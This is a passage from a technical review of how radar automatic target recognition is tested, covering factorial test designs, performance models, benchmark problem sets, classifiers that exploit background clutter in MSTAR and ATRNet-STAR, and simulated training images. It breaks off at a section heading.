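Here $p$ is the probability of detection, $x_1$ is 1 with camouflage and 0 without, and $x_2$ is 1 with a revetment and 0 without. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of detection. Software finds the coefficients that make the observed hits and misses most probable and computes a standard error for each, so the tester can see which effects are large relative to their uncertainty.

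For algorithm 1 with its target's turret forward, the coefficients are $b_0=2.20$, $b_1=b_2=-0.46$ and $b_{12}=-1.11$. They are easier to follow as odds:

- With neither factor, the odds of detection are 9 to 1, or 90 percent.
- Either factor alone multiplies the odds by 0.63, which gives 85 percent.
- Both factors without an interaction would multiply the odds by 0.63 twice, leaving 3.6 to 1, or 78 percent.
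- The interaction multiplies the odds by a further 0.33, leaving 1.2 to 1, or 54 percent.

A one-at-a-time test can't estimate $b_{12}$. The product $x_1x_2$ is zero in every condition the test includes, so any value of $b_{12}$ fits the data equally well.

Working with odds also keeps every prediction between 0 and 100 percent. If an algorithm starts at 90 percent and five factors each lower that by 20 percentage points, subtraction gives minus 10 percent.

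### What the half fraction gives up

Four conditions are enough to estimate an average level and three single-factor effects, which statisticians call main effects. They are too few to estimate interactions as well, so any interactions distort the estimates of the main effects.

To see how, code each factor as +1 when present and −1 when absent, as Higdon did. In all four conditions of the half fraction, the revetment's value is exactly the opposite of the turret's value times the camouflage's value:

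$$x_R=-x_Tx_C$$

The tester therefore can't separate the effect of revetments from the interaction between turret and camouflage, and can estimate only $b_R-b_{TC}$. The other two main effects have the same problem. In the invented data, the true turret coefficient is −0.5 and the interaction between camouflage and revetment is −0.3. Even with unlimited images, the turret estimate from the half fraction would be −0.2, so turning the turret would look less harmful than it is.

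The next table shows what each four-condition design would predict for algorithm 1 with unlimited images and a logistic model without interactions:

| Condition | True detection rate | One at a time | Half fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 90% | 90% (tested) | 90% (tested) |
| Turret | 85% | 85% (tested) | 86% |
| Camouflage | 85% | 85% (tested) | 80% |
| Revetment | 85% | 85% (tested) | 72% |
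| Turret and camouflage | 73% | 78% | 73% (tested) |
| Turret and revetment | 64% | 78% | 64% (tested) |
| Camouflage and revetment | 54% | 78% | 54% (tested) |
| All three | 19% | 69% | 44% |

The half fraction underestimates performance with a revetment alone. The one-at-a-time design greatly overestimates performance under combinations of factors, which is the more dangerous error for combat planning. Both designs badly overestimate performance with all three factors present. The other half of the full design, which tests the three single changes and the triple combination, would have measured that case directly.

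### The comparison on simulated data

Higdon simulated all the performance data used to compare the methods, without radar images or real recognition software. For each condition, a computer used the invented probabilities to draw a hit or a miss for each of 40 imaginary images. The correct answers were therefore known, and the methods could be checked against them.

In this sample, adding up the losses from each condition alone gave the wrong ranking for a camouflaged tank with a turned turret. The sums put algorithm 2 ahead by 75 percent to 70, but on simulated data for that combination, algorithm 1 led by 73 percent to 48.

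Averaged over all eight conditions, algorithm 1 was better, with a true detection rate of 69 percent against 56 percent. To conclude this with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs a test statistic above 1.96. The one-at-a-time data gave 0.7, or 1.63 in an analysis that included viewing direction. The half fraction gave 3.26 from the same number of images. Higdon attributed the rise from 0.7 to 1.63 to the more detailed image records. This explanation is doubtful because the second analysis also left out three interaction terms, and viewing direction had no detectable effect of its own.

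Higdon then repeated the comparison on 32 other sets of invented probabilities:

- The existing method missed the true detection rates by about 10 percentage points on average.
- Testing all eight conditions reduced the error by 4.5 points, though it took twice as many images.
- The half fraction reduced it by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.6). It helped more when the average detection rate was far from 50 percent.
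- Logistic regression raised the number of confidence intervals that contained the true value from about five in eight to about seven in eight, partly by making the intervals wider.

So the case for the full factorial design is much stronger than for the half fraction. The simulation also favored logistic regression, because a logistic model had generated the data. The thesis does show that testing one condition at a time would not reveal the interactions, but because they were built into the simulation, it can't show how common or strong they are in real radar images.

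### How fast the combinations multiply

With $k$ factors at $m$ levels each, a full factorial design has $m^k$ conditions. A one-at-a-time design with two levels has only $k+1$.

| Factors | One at a time, two levels | All combinations, two levels | All combinations, five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 125 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | 78,125 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 9.8 million |
| 15 | 16 | 32,768 | 30.5 billion |

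At 40 images per combination, testing every combination of seven two-level factors would take 5,120 images of each vehicle, and fifteen factors would take 1.3 million. A factor such as turret angle could reasonably have five levels, which would require even more images.

Higdon proposed testing in rounds and analyzing each round before planning the next. With seven factors, the testers would start with 16 of the 128 two-level conditions to find out which factors matter. If three did not matter, a second round of 36 runs would measure the other four and their interactions. A third round of 11 runs could then examine two factors at five levels each. The three rounds would take 63 runs in total, instead of more than 78,000.

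The saving depends on dropping the right factors in the first round, and the thesis overstates what that round can show. It says that 16 conditions are enough to estimate all seven main effects and all the two-factor interactions. Seven factors have 21 two-factor interactions, so with the main effects and the average level there are 29 unknowns, which 16 conditions can't determine. A standard 16-condition design can at best separate the main effects from the interactions. The interactions remain mixed with each other, as the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, explains for designs of this type. For seven factors, they fall into seven groups of three. If one interaction in a group hurts performance and another helps, they can cancel out, and the testers may drop a factor that matters.

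Testers can reduce this risk by using what they know about the radar. If they suspect that nets and revetments hide the same parts of a tank, they can choose a fraction of the combinations that keeps the effect of that pair separate from the effects of other pairs. They can also test a few of the worst combinations they can think of, even if the design leaves them out.

### Predicting performance instead of measuring it

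A fitted logistic equation is a simple performance model. Ross, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *ATR performance modeling concepts*, describe such models as using operating conditions to predict the probability of each report the recognizer might make. An accurate model can estimate performance under conditions that nobody tested.

Dudgeon's 1998 assessment for Lincoln Laboratory reviewed more ambitious models, meant to estimate how well any algorithm could do with a given sensor. Designers wanted to know, for example, whether doubling a radar's resolution would raise detection to 90 percent in a suburb, or how much a second look from another direction would help. Calculating this is much cheaper than building the radar to find out.

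Many of these models estimate the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible decision rule. Suppose two equally common vehicles differ in one measured feature, whose values follow bell curves of equal spread with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. The best rule puts the dividing line halfway between the averages, and its error rate is

$$P_{\text{error}}=\Phi(-d/2)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For $d=2$ the error is 16 percent, and for $d=4$ it is 2.3 percent. If a classifier that uses this feature already has an error rate of 17 percent at $d=2$, a cleverer algorithm would gain almost nothing.

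In one of the studies that Dudgeon reviewed, William Irving and two colleagues modeled whether a detector that used only the positions of bright points could find 90 percent of targets with 0.001 false alarms per square kilometer. Their model predicted that it could not. This result is useful because measuring such a low false-alarm rate in the field would require an impractically large test area.

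Other predictions were too optimistic. Fred Garber and Ed Zelnio compared their predictions with 1,512 radar returns from three aircraft and found that they had considerably underestimated the error rate. Irving and another colleague modeled the background as random noise, which did not capture real terrain with treelines, shadows and man-made objects.

Assuming a bell curve is a common source of such errors because real radar data often contain more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. In the bright-pixel test described earlier, a threshold of four standard deviations lets through 32 ground cells per square kilometer if brightness follows a bell curve, but about 6,700 if it follows an exponential distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

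Estimating the real distribution is difficult because of the same shortage of data. Dudgeon cites a warning that this is difficult with more than five variables and futile with more than 20, unless the engineer already knows the general form of the distribution. An image chip has thousands of pixels, each a variable. Mathematically, no finite set of training data can guarantee any lower limit on the Bayes error except zero. Performance models can reduce the testing needed where their assumptions are sound, but checking those assumptions requires images from the conditions being modeled.

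The field has not settled on a standard model. Ross, Baker and their coauthors wrote in 2016 that engineers had developed many models, but that an existing one rarely fits a particular need. Scherreik (2024), in *Classifier models for SAR ATR performance prediction*, notes that traditional models are handcrafted and rely on expert judgment and limited real data, and sees an opportunity in better synthetic images. Researchers were also still studying how to choose which conditions to sample in 2024, when Zelnio, Garber and colleagues published *Operating condition sampling strategies for evaluating ATR performance*.

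### Standard problem sets

Sharing data is another way to get more use from it. In November 2000 the Pentagon asked the ATR Working Group to write guidelines for problem sets, the standard packages with a sequestered portion for government tests. Each was to include training and test images, the true labels, a list of required experiments and a common method of analysis, so that different developers' results could be compared.

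Whoever assembles a problem set must also choose which combinations of conditions to include. If the public images show nets and revetments separately and the withheld images show them together, the government's test can reveal an interaction that the developers had no chance to tune for. Withholding images does not help reveal that interaction if both the public and withheld images change only one condition at a time.

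In August 2003, AFRL released a different kind of problem set, for recognizers that keep learning after deployment. Letting a system learn from the conditions it meets is another response to the shortage, since the training data can't cover every condition. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)* (Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, 2004) describes the package. Version 1.0 had no withheld portion because all its images came from the MSTAR public release.

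The recommended training set is deliberately small, with 72 chips of a single T-72 and 72 of easy natural clutter. The recognizer then goes through ten "missions" of 120 images. For each image, it outputs whether a target is present and how probable that is. The software then provides the correct answer, and the recognizer may update itself before the next image. In service, human analysts would supply those answers and would sometimes be wrong, but Version 1.0 does not simulate their errors.

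Most of the missions vary one thing at a time. Mission 2 is the baseline, with T-72s in varied states, moderate clutter and a test object called Slicy as a decoy. Missions 3 and 4 change only the share of targets, mission 5 only the clutter, and missions 7 and 8 only the types of target. Mission 6 adds a truck and a bulldozer as decoys and makes decoys more common. Missions 9 and 10 change nearly everything at once, so the tester can't tell which combination made a recognizer do badly there. Users can define their own missions, so they could build a factorial set.

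The available images limit the possible missions. The ten missions use depression angles of 15 to 17 degrees, and Wise and colleagues had to leave out vehicles with moved parts because the public data have no images of them at those angles. No set of missions built from these data can test how a turned turret affects recognition at 15 degrees.

The package scores calibration as well as the ability to separate targets from everything else:

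$$\text{score}=\frac{E+(1-D)}{2}$$

$D$ is the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. To find $E$, the software sorts the answers by stated probability, splits them into five equal groups, and measures how far each group's average stated probability is from its actual share of targets. Lower scores are better.

Very different recognizers can get the same score. One that ranks images well ($D=0.9$) but gives badly wrong probabilities ($E=0.4$) scores 0.25. So does one that can't tell a tank from a tree and gives every image the correct average probability ($D=0.5$, $E=0$).

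The software also scores each quarter of a mission to show whether the recognizer is improving. A quarter has 30 images, so each of the five groups has six. If a recognizer correctly gives each of six images a 50 percent chance of being a target, the share that are targets will still typically differ from 50 percent by about 20 points. Wise and colleagues warn that $E$ depends on sample size and advise users to compare only samples of similar size.

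Adaptation also weakens what can be inferred from a test without failures. The rule of three assumes that the failure rate is the same in every trial, but a recognizer that updates itself after each image may have a different rate by the end of the test. Its score reflects earlier versions of the recognizer, and what it learns after the test depends on where it is used.

By mid-January 2004, 41 people had downloaded AdaptSAPS from AFRL's site, and it had been downloaded 295 times from a site for MATLAB users. Many who answered AFRL's questionnaire were still experimenting and had no real conclusions to report. The developers hoped user feedback would shape a Version 2.0, with imperfect human answers and perhaps synthetic changes to the images. The MATLAB download page, *Adaptive SAR ATR Problem Set (AdaptSAPS) Version 1.0* (Ross, 2003), lists no later version.

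## High scores on public radar datasets that came from the background

The usual experiment on the public MSTAR radar images trains a classifier on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and tests it on images taken at 15 degrees. Neural networks now correctly identify which of ten vehicle types is in the image about 99 percent of the time, but a classifier can get much of that score from the background alone.

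This is possible because each vehicle stood on the same patch of ground in both sets of images. A change of two degrees barely alters how grass looks to a radar, but patches differ from one another because taller, denser or wetter grass changes the strength and texture of the echo. If the ground around the T-72 is a little brighter than the ground around the BMP-2 in both sets, a classifier can separate the two vehicles by measuring the brightness of the grass. Engineers call this background correlation, and a classifier that relies on it has learned a shortcut. Details of the data collection that might fully explain the correlation are not public.

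### Early warnings about the grass

Before deep networks reached this field, Schumacher and Rosenbach showed in *ATR of Battlefield Targets by SAR* (2004) that several recognition methods scored high on MSTAR by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared. Mousa Shaya recounts this finding in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*.

Later researchers found the same effect in neural networks. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing found that a network with 97.6 percent accuracy relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. The clutter was hardly necessary, since they got 97.2 percent accuracy from images of the target alone. In the same year, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and its accuracy was over 40 percent.

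Schumacher and Rosenbach also compared MSTAR with a set of about 4,000 images of nine vehicle types from QinetiQ, a British defense company. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the QinetiQ images as less ideal than MSTAR's, with vehicles off center and stronger clutter. Schumacher and Rosenbach warned against extrapolating from MSTAR results to real conditions, but more than half of studies on recognizing targets in SAR images still rely on MSTAR, according to Liu and colleagues.

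### What a trained network uses

Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2021), took a neural network that scored 98 percent on the ten MSTAR vehicles and blacked out parts of the test images without retraining it. The average results hide large differences between vehicles:

| Test image | All ten vehicles | ZSU air-defense vehicle | BTR-70 carrier | ZIL truck |
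|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Target hidden | 27% | 4% | 29% | 97% |
| Clutter hidden | 33% | 99% | 5% | 34% |
| Target only | 34% | 99% | 6% | 36% |
| Clutter only | 23% | 4% | 70% | 97% |

On average, hiding the clutter reduced accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. The network recognized the ZSU from the vehicle, but it recognized the BTR-70 mostly from the clutter. The ZIL truck's 97 percent is harder to interpret. The clutter around it may be distinctive, or the network may default to "ZIL" when no class clearly fits, as Belloni and colleagues suggest. Counting how often the network labeled other vehicles "ZIL" would help distinguish between these explanations.

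The 34 percent for the target alone may mostly reflect the unfamiliar input, since a vehicle cut out against pure black is unlike anything in the training images. Also, some echoes bounce between the vehicle and the ground and land outside the vehicle's outline, so part of what this test counts as clutter may be real information about the vehicle.

Shaya dealt with the first complication by training a new network on each kind of masked image. The network was ConvNeXt-Small, a standard image classifier already trained on photographs. It scored 99.1 percent on whole MSTAR chips and 98.5 percent on the vehicle alone. Shaya then set the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-pixel chip to zero, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still scored 73.3 percent, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

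When Shaya blacked out a smaller square, 64 pixels wide, the score was 74.9 percent, only 1.6 points higher than with the wider mask. Most of the stray echoes from the vehicle should land close to it, so if they carried the information, the wider mask should have lowered the score much more. The effect also appears without a large pretrained network. A small network trained from scratch scored 80.6 percent on whole chips and 61.8 percent on the frame.

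### Dividing the credit between regions

Training on the background alone measures how much information the background holds. It does not measure how much a network uses when it also has the vehicle. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, estimated this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the three regions of the image, and the winnings are the network's score for the correct class. The credit for region $i$ is

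$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $n=3$, $S$ runs over every set of regions that leaves out $i$, $|S|$ is the number of regions in the set, and $v(S)$ is the network's score when the image keeps only those regions. Li and colleagues replaced the rest with faint random noise. In words, they add the regions back one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the score rises when region $i$ arrives.

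Suppose a network gives these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Regions kept | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Target | 5 |
| Clutter | 2 |
| Shadow | 1 |
| Target and clutter | 9 |
| Target and shadow | 7 |
| Clutter and shadow | 4 |
| All three | 12 |

Clutter adds 2 points when it comes first, 4 when it comes second, after the target, 3 when it comes second, after the shadow, and 5 when it comes last. It comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so its average credit is (2 × 2 + 4 + 3 + 2 × 5)/6 = 3.5, or 29 percent of the full 12 points. The target gets 6.5 and the shadow gets the remaining 2.

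The researchers applied this to eight networks trained on MSTAR. Five of them are enough to show the range:

| Network | Clutter | Target | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31% | 41% | 28% | 92.8% |
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

Clutter received more credit than the vehicle in four of the eight networks. This can't be inferred from the accuracy column. AM-CNN and ConvNeXt-Tiny are one point apart in accuracy, yet clutter's share is nearly twice as large in ConvNeXt-Tiny. The shares are approximate because they depend on what replaces a hidden region, and because the outlines came from computer models of the vehicles that do not always fit the images.

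Li and colleagues also looked for the cue itself. They measured the signal-to-clutter ratio,

$$\text{SCR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\text{mean brightness of the target}}{\text{mean brightness of the clutter}}$$

and found that each class had its own typical ratio, which was nearly the same in the training and test images. For the four classes with the lowest ratios, the target's credit in A-ConvNet was negative, meaning that on average A-ConvNet named the vehicle more easily when noise replaced it.

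To test whether the ratio was a cause, they rescaled the clutter in each image so that the ratio took a random value between 11 and 14 decibels. This made the target about 3.5 to 5 times as bright as the ground, whatever its class. Clutter's share fell, so the networks had been using brightness as one of their cues. But the larger networks still relied on clutter. Rescaling changes the ground's brightness but not its texture, and the researchers concluded that large networks can memorize the texture too.

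### A larger dataset with the same shortcut

The use of a single grassy site is an obvious possible cause, and Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR to cover more varied settings. A drone with antennas for two radar bands imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, at a factory, on sandstone, in woodland and on bare soil. It flew at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees and recorded each view in four polarizations, which are combinations of the directions in which the radio waves vibrate when sent and received. The team also placed each vehicle off center in its chip by a random amount. The project took nearly two years. The published total of 194,324 images includes each chip in two coordinate systems, so about 97,000 chips are distinct.

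The dataset's standard test assigns 70 percent of the images to training and 30 percent to testing at random. ConvNeXt scored 96.0 percent on it. In a harder official test, a network trains on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and has to name vehicles in the other three. Shaya ran the masking controls on both, with a square 80 pixels wide around each vehicle:

| Input | Random split | Training scenes | New scenes |
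|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle removed | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle alone | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Position of the mask alone | 5.2% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

Guessing would score 2.5 percent. The whole-chip score on the random split is below 96.0 because Shaya capped the training images at 800 per vehicle. The scores in the "training scenes" column come from images Shaya set aside to decide when to stop training, so they may be slightly too high.

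Even with five scenes, the network could often identify the vehicle from the background in the standard test. With the vehicle blacked out, it was right 63.3 percent of the time, about 25 times the rate expected from guessing. The last row shows that the location of the black square does not explain this accuracy.

The random split is a likely cause. Liu and colleagues write that time and cost kept them from moving the vehicles often. Many test images therefore show a vehicle on ground that also appears in the training images. Each view also has images in four polarizations, which increases the overlap. If the split treats every image separately, each of the other three polarizations of a test view has a 70 percent chance of being in the training set, and the chance that at least one is there is $1-0.3^3$, or 97 percent.

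Some of the 63.3 percent may still come from the vehicles. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a truck 3 meters high casts a radar shadow 11 meters long. The edge of the square is only about five or six meters from its center, so part of that shadow would remain visible. Shadows probably don't explain much of the score, though, because their shapes should also help in new scenes, where the network scored only 6.9 percent with the vehicle removed.

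### What happens on new ground

The network scored 96.8 percent in familiar scenes and 22.8 percent in new ones. Masking the ground lowered its score by two points in the familiar scenes but raised it by eight in the new ones, where the background had been hurting recognition. The score rose at all three new sites. Liu and colleagues had suspected that background clutter caused the low scores in this test, and Shaya's control measures that effect directly.

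Yet the mask recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. One reason may be that a "vehicle alone" image still contains much ground, since the square holds 6,400 pixels and the median box around a vehicle holds about 2,000. The vehicles also look different in the new scenes, because buildings and roadside trees block part of the radar beam and, in the woodland, echoes from nearby trees fall on top of the vehicles. A mask cannot restore bright points that a building has hidden. The training data were also thin, with 29 of the 40 vehicles appearing in only one of the two training scenes.

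### A model pretrained on radar images

ConvNeXt was trained on photographs before radar images. A network trained on radar images from the start might learn more about vehicles. *SARATR-X* (2024) presents such a network as a foundation model, which learns general features from a large collection of images and then needs only a little further training for each task. The network learned by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 unlabeled radar images. The paper reports high performance across several target datasets and describes the model as a step toward generalized target recognition.

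Shaya ran the same controls on SARATR-X. On whole chips, it matched ConvNeXt, scoring 99.1 percent on MSTAR and 91.3 percent on ATRNet-STAR's random split. With the vehicle removed, it beat ConvNeXt by 5.9 points on MSTAR and 4.2 points on ATRNet-STAR. In new scenes, it scored 16.8 percent on whole chips and 26.1 percent on the vehicle alone.

Shaya's experiment shows that SARATR-X extracts more information from the background than ConvNeXt does when neither has anything else to use. It does not establish Shaya's broader conclusion that SARATR-X relies on the background more. Shapley values or masks applied after training could measure how much it uses the background when the vehicle is present. Training a network to fill in missing patches of terrain could plausibly teach it a lot about terrain, which might explain the difference, but Shaya did not test this.

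It is also unclear which of the two networks does better in new scenes. ConvNeXt led by 6 points in Shaya's test, while SARATR-X led by 3 in the official results, so the ranking seems to depend on how they are trained. Shaya used one training recipe for each network and had to enlarge the chips to the size SARATR-X requires. Neither set of results suggests that pretraining on radar images solves the problem of changing scenes.

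### Gaps in the angles and in the library

Shaya also measured what a change of depression angle costs. The amount of training data stayed at 230 chips per vehicle throughout, so that adding an angle never added data. These are the results for networks trained at a single angle:

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
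| 30° | 58.5% | – | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | – | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | – |

Over all 14 combinations of training angles, accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. The size of the gap only partly explains the errors, because accuracy can differ widely between equal gaps. It was 71 percent going from 30 to 45 degrees, but 42 percent going from 45 to 60.

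Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. At a gap of 15 degrees, the average was 57.9 percent with one training angle and 56.3 percent with three. Adding a distant angle could lower the score, because its images took the place of more useful ones closer to the test angle. Shaya did not test whether more data at every angle would change this, but the official results for ConvNeXt are suggestive. It trained on all of the 15-degree images, about 600 per vehicle, and scored 63 percent at 30 degrees, 45 percent at 45 and 21 percent at 60. The training methods also differed, but the score at the largest gap was no better with more than twice the data.

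A military reference library is more likely to be patchy than to lack an angle altogether. It may have most vehicles at a given angle and none of a few new ones. Shaya simulated this with 30 vehicles that had training images at two angles and 10 that had them at only the first, and then tested everything at the second:

| Training angle of the missing vehicles → test angle | Their accuracy if no vehicle has images at the test angle | Their accuracy if the other 30 do | Accuracy on the other 30 | Missing vehicles reported as one of the 30 |
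|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 69% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 90% |

The missing vehicles did worse when the others had complete coverage. Shaya attributes this to another shortcut. Only those 30 vehicles appeared at the second angle in training, so an image's resemblance to that angle became a clue that the answer was one of them. An overall score would hide this. In the last row, accuracy over all 40 vehicles would be about 54 percent, more than double the 22 percent for a library with no images at that angle, even though the ten missing vehicles have become almost unrecognizable.

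Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, but the experiment counted labels and did not measure the network's confidence, and the network had no "unknown" label. The practical advice applies whether or not the network was confident. The depression angle is known in flight, so the software can compare it with the angles of the library's images of each candidate vehicle and send the case to an analyst when the difference is large.

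All of Shaya's experiments used brightness images, without the phase that a radar also records. The angles were 15 degrees apart, so the experiments give no estimate for smaller gaps.

### The network that learned the weather

In a far better-known story with a similar point, an army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network works perfectly, even on photographs that the researchers had held back, but fails on a new set. Someone then notices that the photographer shot the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

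The tank experiment probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story going back to 1992, when Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told it in an article and called it a legend. The versions differ on the decade, the country, the number of photographs and whether the clue was clouds, shadows, the time of day or how a laboratory had developed the film. None can be traced to a report of the experiment. The blog post *Detecting Tanks* adds that many people would have worked on such a project, but none has come forward to correct the record.

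The tank story resembles a real project. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a layered classifier to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested afterward that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Fredkin did not report that anyone checked. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* proposes that the talk concerned Kanal's project and that Fredkin's suggestion became a finding as the story was retold. This link is a reasonable guess. If it is right, Fredkin's suggestion was probably wrong, because the project's image processing removed differences in overall brightness.

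Papers on MSTAR tend to cite a different example, a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. That classifier was real, but its designers deliberately made it bad to see whether people would notice.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that a modern network is unlikely to make the tank mistake, because engineers normalize brightness, vary the training images and start from networks already trained on large collections of photographs. If biased datasets often ruined systems in service, the essay adds, people would have real examples to tell. The MSTAR results are evidence against the first claim, since Shaya's ConvNeXt had all three protections and still learned the shortcut. But these are benchmark results, and none shows a fielded system failing this way.

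The radar case is also less dramatic than the legend, and harder to notice. The network in the legend had learned nothing about tanks, so it failed on the first new photographs. A network trained on MSTAR can learn both the vehicle and the ground, and it will keep scoring 99 percent until someone tests it on images of the vehicles in other locations.

### Controls and fixes

Several controls can expose a background shortcut, and they answer different questions:

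- Train and test with the object blacked out. A score well above guessing means that the background gives away the class. The mask should be the same size for every image, or its outline will reveal the size of the vehicle.
- Train and test on the object alone. If this beats the whole image in a new place, the background is doing harm there.
- Train on the shape of the mask with no image at all, in case the object's position is a clue.
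- Hide regions after training, or compute their Shapley values, to find out what one particular network uses.
- Put the test vehicles on different ground. Shaya cites work by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50 and 60 percent when they swapped the clutter.
- Hold back a whole site, so that no ground appears in both training and testing.

The first two tests need only two extra training runs, and Shaya recommends that researchers report the results beside every accuracy figure. Holding back a site is the most direct test, but it requires images of the same classes from at least two sites.

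The simplest fix is to mask the ground, which brought the eight-point gain in new scenes. Shaya placed the masks using the dataset's own boxes around the vehicles. A fielded system would have to find each vehicle first, and errors in doing so would reduce the gain. A common alternative is to cut many slightly different crops from each image. An 88-pixel crop can be taken from 41 × 41 = 1,681 positions in a 128-pixel chip. Training on these crops teaches a network to tolerate an off-center vehicle, but they all still show the same ground.

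Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, tried to make the network itself ignore the ground. They added a second network that multiplies each feature by a weight, and an extra term in the training objective that rewards correct answers from the weighted features. The aim is for features of the vehicle to get large weights and features of the ground small ones. On MSTAR's usual test, accuracy rose in all four networks they tried:

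| Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 91.5% | 95.6% |
| VGG16 | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| ResNet18 | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 98.4% | 99.2% |

VGG16 also improved from 96.4 to 98.4 percent on four vehicles at 30 degrees, and from 90.9 to 94.0 percent on unfamiliar variants of the T-72.

These gains are weak evidence that the networks stopped using the background. Nothing in the training identifies which features belong to the ground. The second network is trained to predict the correct labels, and on MSTAR the grass helps to predict them. The second network also adds much computing capacity, which could raise the scores by itself. Dong and colleagues tested only on MSTAR, where the ground in the test images matches the ground in the training images. Testing on the background alone or on images from a new site would have been more informative.

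HDANet, an earlier design by some of the ATRNet-STAR team, is trained to outline the vehicle as well as name it. It had the best official score in ATRNet-STAR's new scenes, 33.6 percent.

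## The SAMPLE dataset: training on simulated radar images and testing on real ones

Images of the same vehicles at many sites would reduce a recognizer's reliance on the background, but collecting them requires flying a radar past real vehicles. No air force can do that for every enemy vehicle, let alone for every position of the turret and hatches. A simulator needs only a digital model of the vehicle. MSTAR's evaluators had already proposed measuring how well recognizers can be trained on synthetic images, and neural networks have made this more important because they need thousands of labeled examples.

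### Computing a radar image from a digital model

Engineers start with a computer-aided design (CAD) model, which describes the vehicle's surface as a mesh of flat facets, and assign a material to each facet. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) describes two programs that turn such a model into radar images. Both come from Scalian, a French company, and the French defense ministry funds its work on them.

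One program, Salsa, traces rays from the radar to the model and follows them through as many as five bounces. At the last facet, it computes the strength and phase of the returning wave. The other, MOCEM, searches the mesh for the shapes that dominate radar echoes, such as plates and the corners where two or three plates meet, and uses a formula for each. In either case, the echoes that fall in one pixel add up as waves:

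$$E=\sum_k a_k\,e^{-4\pi i r_k/\lambda}$$

Here $a_k$ is the strength of echo $k$, $r_k$ is half its round-trip path length, and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. An error of a quarter wavelength in $r_k$, which is less than 8 millimeters at MSTAR's wavelength of 3.1 centimeters, reverses the sign of that echo. A slightly misplaced hatch in the CAD model can therefore darken a pixel that is bright in the real image. The program then blurs the result to the radar's resolution and adds electronic noise.

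Solving the full wave equations would take too long for thousands of images, so both programs treat radar waves mostly as rays. To save more time, they calculate the echoes for a single radar position in the middle of the flight path. A real radar combines hundreds or thousands of pulses sent from different points along the path, and shadows shift and some echoes fade as it moves. The simulated vehicles also lack dents and dirt, and the simulated ground usually lacks rocks, plants and slopes.

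*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, a 2026 paper by much of the same team, measured the cost of one omission. The researchers trained networks on simulated images alone and tested them on the usual 3,203 measured MSTAR chips. Only the treatment of waves that bounce between the vehicle and the ground changed:

| Simulated ground | Accuracy on measured images |
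|---|---|
| No bounces between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Perfectly flat | 79.4% |
| Rough, worst of nine surfaces | 82.3% |
| Rough, best of nine surfaces | 86.4% |

Flat ground acts like a mirror and produces sharper echoes than real soil. The researchers could identify the best surface only by testing on measured images, which a developer would not have for a new vehicle. Choosing among the nine surfaces at random during training removed the need to identify the best one and gave a score of 86.5 percent.

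### Matched pairs of measured and simulated images

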